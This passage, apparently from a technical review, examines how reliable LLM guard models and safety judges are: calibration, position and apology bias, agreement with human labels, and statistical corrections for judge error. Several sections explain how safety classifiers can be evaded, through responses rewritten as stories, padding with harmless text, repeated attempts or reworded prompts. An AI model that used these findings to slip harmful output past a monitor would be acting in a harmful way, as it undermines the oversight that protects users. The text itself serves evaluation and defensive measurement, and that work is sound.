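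The first broad test, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), covered nine guard models and 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, which was more than their accuracy justified.

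Calibration also depended on the source of the text. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F-score of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9%. Llama Guard 2 had a calibration error of 5.8% on responses written by Qwen and 39.4% on those by Zephyr. A service that replaces its chat model may therefore need to recheck its guard model's calibration.

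One remedy, temperature scaling, uses the same formula as the decoding setting, but its purpose is to make the probabilities match the observed frequencies. It divides the model's raw scores by a number chosen on labelled data. If that number is 2 for an overconfident guard model, a message with a 0.01 probability of being unsafe moves to 0.09, which puts it over a threshold of 0.05. No verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5. In the 2024 test, temperature scaling worked better for responses, while contextual calibration worked better for prompts. Contextual calibration corrects for the model's scores on an input with no content and needs no labelled data.

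The table shows some results from a more recent comparison by Lek and colleagues. The calibration measures are averages over seven datasets, and the F-score is an average over six of them, because the seventh contains only harmless prompts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct label.

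| Guard model | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss | F-score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 | 84.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 | 78.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 | 84.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 | 82.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8% | 0.183 | 0.64 | 35.3 |

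NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same expected calibration error, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high. A model that gave every message a probability of 0.5 would have a log loss of only 0.69. Llama Guard 4 must have made some mistakes with extreme confidence, since a wrong label with 99.99% confidence adds 9.2 to the sum and one with 60% confidence adds 0.9. Such mistakes have little effect on the expected calibration error if they are rare, but they matter for a cautious service because an unsafe message with a score of 0.0001 gets past any practical threshold.

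LLaDA-Guard did best on all three calibration measures, although its calibration error is less than one percentage point lower than Llama Guard 3's. Its lead over Qwen3Guard is larger, partly because Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which they considered its best-performing mode. In that mode, Qwen3Guard's F-score on ToxicChat was 68.9, compared with 77.6 for LLaDA-Guard, but Wang and Li report 82.8 for Qwen3Guard's loose mode on the same dataset. Strict mode also counts controversial messages as unsafe, which probably raised Qwen3Guard's calibration error on datasets with a narrower definition of unsafe.

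Calibration figures from different studies aren't directly comparable, even for the same model. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 13.9% in the 2024 test and 7.1% in Lek and colleagues' test, while WildGuard had 33.8% and 20.6%. Different prompts or ways of grouping the scores might explain these gaps, which are larger than most of the differences between models in the table. A service should therefore measure calibration with its own software and messages.

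*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has much lower reported errors, but on a different task, which is to estimate from the first few tokens of a response the chance that the finished response will be unsafe. A service can then stop the response early. For training and testing, the chat model completes each response 16 times at T = 1, and the correct value is the fraction of completions labelled unsafe by a judge model that the researchers trained. For responses by Qwen3-8B to one set of prompts, ProbGuard's calibration error after ten tokens was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best of 13 other methods and 42.0% for Llama Guard 3.

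The design of the comparison favours ProbGuard. Llama Guard 3 labels only the text it receives, so it can correctly label a response's harmless first ten tokens as safe even if most continuations would be harmful. ProbGuard also learned from the same judge that supplied the correct values in the test, so the judge's consistent mistakes would not show up as calibration error. Huang and colleagues claim that ProbGuard has the best calibration in all nine combinations of chat model and dataset. Their results support this for the Brier score, but in one combination another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower calibration error (9.4% against 9.9%).

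ProbGuard's estimates also depend on the temperature of the chat model. A response that becomes unsafe in 25% of continuations at T = 1 has only one continuation under greedy decoding, so its risk is either 0% or 100%. If the service runs its chat model at a different temperature from the one used in training, the estimates may not be calibrated.

A perfectly calibrated score can become too high when unsafe messages are rarer in use than in the test. Lek and colleagues turn LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Suppose a score is accurate under that assumption, but only 1% of a service's messages are unsafe. If the messages of each type otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds that a message is unsafe are 99 times lower than the score indicates. A score of 0.90 then corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in the test but 1 to 11 on the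 service, or a probability of about 8%.

The rule for setting the threshold still applies, but to the corrected probability. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag a message when its corrected probability is above 0.05, which corresponds to an original score of 0.84. Applying the 0.05 threshold to the original scores would flag even messages with about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being unsafe.

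## Comparisons with human labels

Researchers compare a classifier's labels with human ones to find mistakes that it makes on every run, since rerunning it can't reveal them. In several studies of judge models, these mistakes are much larger than the variation between runs.

### Random error and systematic error

Suppose careful people would give a response a score of 4 out of 10. Over many runs, a judge model's scores for it average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the judge's average and the correct score is systematic error, or bias. The scatter around the average is random error. If an evaluator averages K independent runs, the expected squared error is

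b² + σ²/K,

where b is the bias and σ is the standard deviation. It is 2 for one run and 1.04 for 25 runs, and no number of runs can bring it below 1. Greedy decoding removes nearly all the scatter, but the score it returns may be just as far from 4. With labels in place of scores, a majority vote settles on the judge's leading label, right or wrong.

Some systematic errors do cancel in other kinds of average. If a judge wrongly passes as many responses as it wrongly fails, the overall pass rate is still correct. A panel that combines a judge that is too strict with one that is too lenient may do better than either alone. Errors don't cancel when they are all in the same direction, for example when every judge underrates the danger of responses written in a certain style.

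### Stable verdicts that depend on position

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models at temperature 0 on three general benchmarks. They used 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench that experts had compared, 350 items from JudgeBench with objectively correct answers, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

Position bias here is how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half when each pair was shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1, but also the highest position bias, 0.192, which means one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest score of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect repeatability and the largest possible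 bias.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an even larger effect of order in small models. When they swapped the order of the two answers, Qwen3-4B gave inconsistent verdicts on 44% of 1,120 pairs and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Across ten runs of Qwen3-4B on their full test (650 questions with 15 pairs each), the variance of its overall inconsistency rate was only 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

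That variance is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because an average over 9,750 pairs would vary little even if each pair were a coin toss. Its variance would be 0.25/9,750, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about twelve times the observed value. If the pairs vary independently, the observed value implies that about 4% of them switch between consistent and inconsistent from one run to the next. Answer order still affected far more verdicts than random variation between runs did.

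Norman and colleagues also argue that the usual measure of agreement with people is too generous because it includes agreement by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the experts agree, and p_e is the share that luck alone would produce. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. Chance can't explain all of this gap. With the chance rate of one third that the paper gives for MT-Bench, 84.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.77. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie. If kappa includes them, the judge's agreement over all pairs was about 67%, and much of the gap comes from how it handled ties.

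The judges' rankings also varied by benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record correctness. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these results may not hold for judges that reason before giving a label.

### The pull of an apology

*Safer or Luckier?* is one of the few studies to measure repeatability, agreement with people and bias in the same judges. Its eleven judges, all models from 2023 and 2024, chose the safer of two responses or declared a tie. The 2,303 pairs came from 576 prompts in five areas of harm. Three trained annotators labelled just under half of the pairs, and the majority label was final. The rest concerned child sexual abuse. Two specialists labelled those pairs, and the more senior one settled disagreements.

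To test for bias, the researchers added an apology to the start of a response, saying that the chatbot could not answer, and left the rest unchanged. They then asked the judge to compare the two versions. The correct verdict was a tie because both versions contained the same answer. The last column of the table shows how much more often the judge chose the apologetic version as safer than it chose the original. The other two columns concern the original pairs, judged at temperature 0.

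| Judge | Votes changed on a rerun | Agreement with people | Net preference for the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.0% | 65% | +40% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | 70% | +46% |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | 62% | −2% |
| Command R | 1.6% | 62% | −49% |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 68% | +83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 71% | +66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 67% | +97% |

Mistral 8x7B never changed its vote but disagreed with people on 35% of pairs. Llama 3 70B agreed with people more often than any other single judge, although its votes were among the least repeatable. Across all eleven judges, those that changed more votes agreed with people slightly more often (a correlation of 0.30), but with so few judges this could easily be chance. Agreement with people also didn't indicate how biased a judge was. The apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus's votes, yet that model tied for the lowest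 agreement rate.

A second test measured the effect on a comparison between two chat models. When GPT-4 Turbo repeated its judgments, 5.7% of votes changed, but the changes mostly cancelled out and the win rates moved by 0.5 percentage points. Adding the apology to all of one chat model's responses shifted the win rate by 15 points on average. An evaluator who repeated the test to check its precision would see the half-point variation but could still be misled by the much larger bias.

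The researchers assumed that an apology doesn't affect safety and didn't collect new human labels for the altered responses. Some people might reasonably consider harmful advice a little less dangerous when a warning comes first. A near-unanimous preference for the apologetic version is harder to defend, as is Command R's strong preference against it.

### Style alone

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, collected new human labels after changing the text. They took 100 model responses from JailbreakBench, a collection for testing judges. A majority of three annotators had labelled 50 of these responses harmful. Another language model then rewrote each response as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with the original labels on 99% to 100% of items.

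Four safety judges labelled each version at temperature 0. The false-negative rate, the share of harmful responses that a judge labels safe, rose by up to 0.24. The last column of the table gives the false-positive rate before and after the change to storytelling.

| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, bullet points | Missed, news | Missed, storytelling | False positives, original and storytelling |
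|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22%, 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10%, 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12%, 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12%, 6% |

The HarmBench classifier, a judge built on Llama 2, missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they read like stories. Each response accounts for 2%, so small differences in the table mean little, but 12 additional misses are unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because the classifier also flagged fewer harmless stories, which partly offset the additional misses.

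These errors can distort a comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the original responses (44 harmful and 11 harmless) and 39 of the stories (32 harmful and 7 harmless), although people found about 50 harmful responses in each set. A model that answers in stories would therefore appear 16 percentage points safer than one that answers plainly. Repeating the evaluation at temperature 0 would give much the same result.

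Llama Guard 3 became stricter with stories while the other three judges became more lenient, so no single correction for style would work for every judge. Deliberate manipulation caused more errors than changes in style did. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to the responses, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original set, labelled all 50 harmful responses safe.

### Responses to attacks

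*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the lowest accuracy. It tests judges on responses to attacks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests. Evaluators rely heavily on judges for this work because an attack can produce thousands of responses. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran five kinds of attack, including asking repeatedly, on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

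People rated 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and paid annotators who had passed a short quiz labelled the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

Four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, then labelled the same responses. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, their average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy varied with the type of attack, the model that wrote the response, and the subject of the request. On unmodified requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for responses by Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for those by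 the larger Gemma model.

A different threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge, one of the four judges, AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, close to the chance level of 0.5.

These figures come from a sample of hard cases. To save effort, the researchers had people label only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Only 1,437 of these, or 22%, were harmful by the human labels, so StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged the rest. Ordinary refusals, which are easy to label, are mostly missing. If a test produced 1,000 responses, and a judge correctly labeled all 900 plain refusals but only 55% of the 100 difficult responses, its overall accuracy would be 95.5%, even though it did little better than chance on the cases that matter most. The sample also contains no harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't show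 how common those are.

This selection probably explains much of the conflict with more favourable results. Llama Guard 3 was 92% accurate on the original responses in *Know Thy Judge*. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 general models and five specialised ones on 534 items, covering harmful behaviour, malicious code, personal information and other topics. GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with human labels when given a suitable prompt. The datasets had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative labels, and only 34 of the items tested whether an attack had succeeded.

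Different definitions of harm may explain some of the judges' errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but they don't seem to be the main problem for Llama 3.1 8B. In the human labels, partial help counts as harmful, and so do instructions that wouldn't work in practice if the model was trying to comply. A judge with a narrower definition would mislabel these items, but its scores should still rise with the five-point human ratings. The researchers found no consistent relationship between Llama 3.1 8B's scores and those ratings.

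False alarms matter most for attacks that try many variations of a prompt and count as successful once a judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, there is a 63% chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers accounted for false alarms.

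### Agreement between judges

Evaluators without human labels often check one judge against another. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested how far such agreement can be trusted. Three judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored writing by 32 models on 100 tasks at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

When Song and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 100 tasks, the judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On individual texts, the correlation between judges was only 0.72. It rarely exceeded 0.80 even at temperature 0, so most of the disagreement can't come from sampling. The researchers describe agreement on individual texts as largely unaffected by temperature, but in their more detailed results for two of the stronger models, the average correlation fell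 from 0.70 at temperature 0 to 0.66 at 0.3 and 0.52 at 1. Raising the temperature therefore seems to add noise to disagreement that is already present at temperature 0.

When the judges did agree, they could all be making the same mistake. One task asked for an investor presentation for a Chinese education company. All three judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to a text that proposed a for-profit school tutoring business, which China had banned in 2021. Agreement also depended on the scoring criteria. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the average correlation for two models was 0.22 and 0.25. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as style and structure, raised it to 0.54 and 0.70, even though each judge still decided what the headings meant. Song and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not tell which set of scores was more accurate.

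*A Coin Flip for Safety* makes that missing comparison for safety judges. On several requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of all items were right on only 17% to 30% of those that the other three had all mislabelled. If their errors were independent, the two ranges would be about the same. A panel of these judges would therefore repeat many of its members' mistakes, and averaging their scores did not produce clear agreement with the human ratings.

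Panels worked better in *Safer or Luckier?*, where the researchers could choose judges with opposite biases. A majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B agreed with people on 70% of pairs and was less sensitive to superficial changes than the other panels tested. Apologies and answer order still influenced the vote. Most judges in the study favoured apologetic answers, so few could balance that bias.

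Judges may also share assumptions about what counts as unsafe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new context or a different definition of safety. The judges could use new information, but their evaluations seldom changed when the context or definition conflicted with their existing assumptions. A service with unusual rules could therefore get the same inappropriate verdicts from every judge on every run.

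### When people disagree

Human labels are also uncertain, which limits how accurate a judge can appear. Suppose 70% of people would call a response unsafe. A judge that always says "unsafe" will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen people agree on it only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. For a set of items with two possible labels, if pairs of people agree at a rate a, no judge can match a single person's labels more often than

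(1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

Feng and colleagues cite a 66% agreement rate between people on AlpacaFarm, a collection of human preferences between model answers. If those were all two-way choices, a model could agree with one person's choice at most 78% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority of several people raises this limit. For the response above, using three annotators raises it from 70% to 78%.

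Biskupski and Kleber used one annotator per item, so they can't measure disagreement between annotators. Norman and colleagues left human ties out of their percentages, and Eiras and colleagues used the majority label of three annotators. *Safer or Luckier?* also used a majority of three for just under half of its pairs. When two responses were equally safe, it encouraged human annotators to pick the better-written or more helpful one but told the judges to declare a tie. A judge that followed its instructions would therefore disagree with some human labels, so the agreement rates of 62% to 71% probably understate how well the judges assessed safety.

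Human error can't explain the results of *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The review of 90 assignments suggests that 5% of its labels are wrong. If the error rate is the same for harmful and harmless responses, about 19% of the responses labelled harmful would be mislabelled, because most responses were harmless. A perfect judge would then score about 90% on the balanced set, far above the judges' 53% to 57%. Disagreement also can't explain the effect of storytelling, since people gave nearly every rewritten response its original label.

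But it may explain some changes between runs, as *Safer or Luckier?* suggests for responses that are about equally safe. If people split 60 to 40 on an item, a judge that splits the same way over repeated runs represents their views better than one that always gives the majority answer. In a test by Feng and colleagues, people's own verdicts on difficult pairs were inconsistent 33% of the time, compared with nearly 25% for the best models.

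When a model's label for an item changes between repeated runs, the change shows only that the model is uncertain, and people may find the same item easy. Researchers could check this by comparing how often labels change on items that divide annotators and on items that don't. If labels change much more often on the items that divide annotators, the changes can help identify items that need a human decision. The comparison would also reveal items that divide annotators but always get the same label from the model, which would look settled from repeated runs alone.

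## The evaluation needed before a safety decision rests on the label

Before relying on a label for safety, people need to know how often it is wrong in each direction and how often it would change on another run. A guard model classifies one message at a time, so each mistake either blocks a harmless message or lets a harmful one through, and users can resend a blocked message. A decision to release a model usually rests on a rate, such as the share of its responses that a judge model labels harmful. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel in that rate, but consistent mistakes don't. Tamba warns that evaluation software can present noise as a safety property if it reports verdicts from a single run with no measure of how much they vary.

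The same test can inform both decisions. The sections below follow the order in which an evaluator would carry it out.

### Recording the configuration

An evaluator should first record everything that can change a label, because otherwise nobody can repeat the test or explain why a later result differs. The record should cover:

- the exact model version, its provider and its number format
- the full prompt, including the template that marks the start and end of each message
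- temperature, top-p, top-k, seed, reasoning effort and token limit, with beam width and length penalty if the software uses them
- the label readout, its threshold and the version of the parser
- the action that follows an unreadable or missing verdict

If the user can't change a setting, the record should give the provider's default and the date.

Seemingly trivial details of the setup can change an evaluation's result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one type of attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable configurations. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's message template and 85% with the default template in a popular software library. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 lowered the rate from 77% to 71%, and leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. The smaller differences could be partly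 noise, but the drop to 47% is too large to ignore.

The parser is also part of the classifier. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets or put extra spaces in its verdicts, so they rewrote their parser to accept these errors. They had to exclude three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked some of the test items. A live service can't exclude such items, so it needs a rule for handling them.

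Suppose a guard model labels 88 of 100 harmful messages "unsafe" and 8 "safe", and gives unreadable output for 4. Its sensitivity is 92% if the service blocks messages with unreadable output and 88% if it allows them. An evaluator who drops those four messages from the test would also report 92%, which is too high for a service that allows them.

### Building the labelled set

The test needs human labels, but labeling a random sample of messages takes a lot of work for few useful labels. If 1% of messages are harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten of them. Evaluators should therefore deliberately add harmful and borderline messages, including rare kinds of harm, and have several people label the borderline ones.

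The number of harmful items limits how precisely the test can measure sensitivity. If the classifier catches a share p of n harmful items, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96. Catching 90 of 100 gives an interval of about 83% to 94%. With 360 of 400 it narrows to between 87% and 93%, so halving the width takes about four times as many items. If the 100 items cover ten categories equally, catching 9 of the 10 in one category gives an interval of 60% to 98%, which is too wide to tell a good category from a bad one.

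Many published test sets are small. According to Beyer and colleagues, the usual ones contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, most of them short, repetitive and in English, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. The real uncertainty is larger because future messages won't exactly resemble the test set.

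Adding difficult items changes the mix of the evaluation set, so evaluators should record how each item was selected. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 10,000 messages. People label all 200 and a random 5% of the rest, which is 490 messages. They find 150 harmful messages among the flagged ones and one among the others. Because only 5% of the unflagged messages were checked, that one represents about 20, and the estimated sensitivity is 150/170 = 88%. Without the weighting it would be 150/151, or 99%. The 88% estimate is very uncertain, because one harmful message in 490 is consistent with up to about 110 in the full 9,800, which would lower sensitivity to 57%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a classifier to find pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, weights its checked reports in a similar way.

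Evaluators should choose the prompt, the settings and the threshold on one part of the set and report results on another. If 20 configurations all have a true sensitivity of 90% and their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 95% by luck when each is tested on 100 harmful items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. A safety classifier may need a larger final part, since 25% of 100 harmful items would leave only 25 to measure sensitivity.

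### Repeating runs at the deployed settings

The evaluator should run every item several times with the configuration the service will use, including realistic server traffic, because a test at other settings would measure a different classifier.

Even if none of 300 independent items changes its label, the true flip rate may be above zero. If the rate is r for a given number of runs, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. In a service that handles a million similar messages a day, a 1% rate would affect 10,000 messages.

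Individual items need even more runs. If a guard model flags a harmful message 90% of the time, the chance that the message passes at least once in five independent tries is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Five correct labels in a row are weak evidence that a message can't get through, because they are consistent with a pass rate of up to 45% per try. If a message passes 10% of the time, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it pass at least once. Beyer and colleagues list confusing success in one attempt with success in many as a common fault in safety research.

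This calculation assumes each try is a new random draw. With greedy decoding, resending the same text will usually produce the same label, so an attacker would have to reword it.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, gives another reason to report results for each item. Two systems can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. Developers can study and fix consistent failures, but unpredictable ones are harder to target. The researchers ran each task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their evidence comes from AI agents, which work in many steps and so have more opportunities to vary than a classifier that gives a one-word answer.

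### Why repeats of one item are not new items

Suppose a guard model labels 100 harmful messages ten times each, catching 90 of them every time and missing the other 10 every time. It has given 900 correct labels out of 1,000, and putting those numbers in the Wilson formula gives an interval of 88% to 92%. That interval is far too narrow, because the extra runs add no information about how the model would label other harmful messages. The right interval is still the one for 90 out of 100, which is 83% to 94%.

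If two runs on the same item have a correlation of ρ, then K runs on each of n items are worth about

nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent items. In the example ρ is 1, so 1,000 labels are worth 100 items. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth 182. Repeats do reduce the random error in an average, but as Miller's variance argument shows, they can't reduce the part that comes from the choice of items.

The same problem arises with 50 rewordings of one harmful request or 50 messages from one user. A simple solution is to resample whole groups when computing the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a model compare 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers. It estimated the uncertainty by drawing 82 papers at random with replacement, using all the pairs from those papers, and repeating this 10,000 times. An evaluator can resample messages in the same way, keeping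 all the runs of each message together.

### Changing one setting at a time

Next, the evaluator should change one setting and label the same items again. If the temperature and the prompt change together, nobody can tell which one caused a difference in the labels. The most useful settings to test are those likely to change in practice, such as the temperature, the reasoning effort, the label readout and the provider.

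The results should include the direction of each flip and the item's human label. The table gives invented results of a temperature change for 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

| Change of label | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe to safe | 12 | 3 |
| Safe to unsafe | 2 | 13 |

The flip rate is 3% and accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, but sensitivity falls by 10 points. The 12 harmful messages that changed from "unsafe" to "safe" matter most because they would now reach users. Three harmless messages also changed from "unsafe" to "safe", but those changes are corrections, so counting these flips without human labels would overstate the number of harmful messages newly missed. If the change in temperature had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 among the harmful messages that changed label would occur about 1.3% of the time.

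Some labels would flip even if the settings stayed the same, so the evaluator should compare the number of flips after a change of setting with the number between two runs of the original configuration. When runs share the same settings, none of them is the baseline, so the direction of a flip, such as "unsafe to safe", has no clear meaning. For these runs, the evaluator can report how many harmful items received the label "safe" at least once, and in what share of runs.

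Testing one setting at a time can miss combined effects. A higher temperature may have little effect when a model answers in one word but a large effect when it reasons first. A service that plans to turn on reasoning and raise the temperature should also test the two changes together.

### Measuring errors at the chosen threshold

The evaluator should set the threshold based on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, and do so before looking at the final part of the labelled set. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate at that threshold describe the classifier, but users will also notice what share of flags are correct, which depends on how common harmful messages are.

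Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 2%. Of 10,000 messages, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 288 flags, or 31%, are right. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of harmful messages.

| Harmful messages | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
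|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items corresponds to the first row, so it can make a classifier look ready to block messages automatically even though most of the messages it flagged in use would be harmless.

*Counting the Uncounted* warns that when one case in a thousand is positive, any false-positive rate much above zero produces more false flags than true ones. With 90% sensitivity, the numbers of false and true flags are equal at a false-positive rate of 0.09%. To show that the rate is lower, an evaluator would need to test about 3,300 harmless items without a false flag.

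The same study reports a specificity (the share of negative items labelled correctly) of 1.000, with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000, based on 174 checked reports. This interval looks too narrow, because a true error rate of 1.7% could still produce no errors in 174 items. The problem would be more serious if the researchers applied their correction to all the crash reports, but they apply it only to reports picked out by an earlier search, 78% of which were true cases.

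### Correcting a measured rate

When a judge model measures how often another model breaks the rules, its mistakes distort the rate. Let θ be the true rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share s of the true violations and a share f of everything else, so the rate it reports is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ to get the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests:

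θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 3% labels 8% of responses as violations, the corrected violation rate is (0.08 − 0.03)/(0.85 − 0.03), or about 6.1%.

The correction sometimes changes the rate very little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. People checked 200 of the add-ons, and the classifier had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 safe ones. The correction raised the estimated rate only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the classifier missed about as many vulnerable add-ons as it wrongly flagged safe ones, but it was still wrong about many individual add-ons.

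A corrected rate is less certain than it looks because s and f are also estimates. Suppose the 8% comes from 1,000 independent responses, and the judge's error rates come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses labeled by humans. The 95% interval for the corrected rate is then about 1.7% to 10.5%. If the release limit is 7%, the raw rate exceeds it and the corrected rate does not, but the interval includes values on both sides of the limit. The developer and the evaluator should therefore agree in advance whether the estimate or the upper end of the interval has to be below the limit.

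More than three quarters of the variance in this example comes from uncertainty about f. Labelling 500 harmless responses instead of 100 narrows the interval to 3.4–8.8%. When violations are rare, it can therefore be best to spend most of the labelling effort on harmless responses, although measuring sensitivity requires putting most of it into violations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive way to divide the labelling that shortens the interval.

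The formula is unreliable when the judge is poor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it requires s to be greater than f, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the two are close. For example, if s is 0.50, f is 0.40 and the reported rate is 42%, the corrected rate is 20%, but if f is actually 0.41, the corrected rate is 11%. The result can also be negative when the reported rate is below f, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets it to zero in that case.

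A judge that misses most violations can report none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 that found no defects in one test of agents handling customers' transactions. Suppose such a judge never raises false alarms and flags none of 300 responses. Its underlying flagging rate could still be as high as 1%, so the true violation rate could be as high as 5%. In the paper's illustration, if the judge flagged one case in ten, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. The paper presents these numbers only as a rough guide, because nobody had measured the false-positive rate and the sensitivity was for kinds of defect, not individual replies.

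The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the new model's responses as on the labelled ones. If it doesn't, the correction can make the estimate worse. For example, half of the responses rewritten as stories were harmful, but the HarmBench classifier flagged only 39% of them all. Correcting that figure with the classifier's error rates on the original responses gives 26%, further from the true share.

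Labelling some of the new model's own responses avoids this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it by

λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

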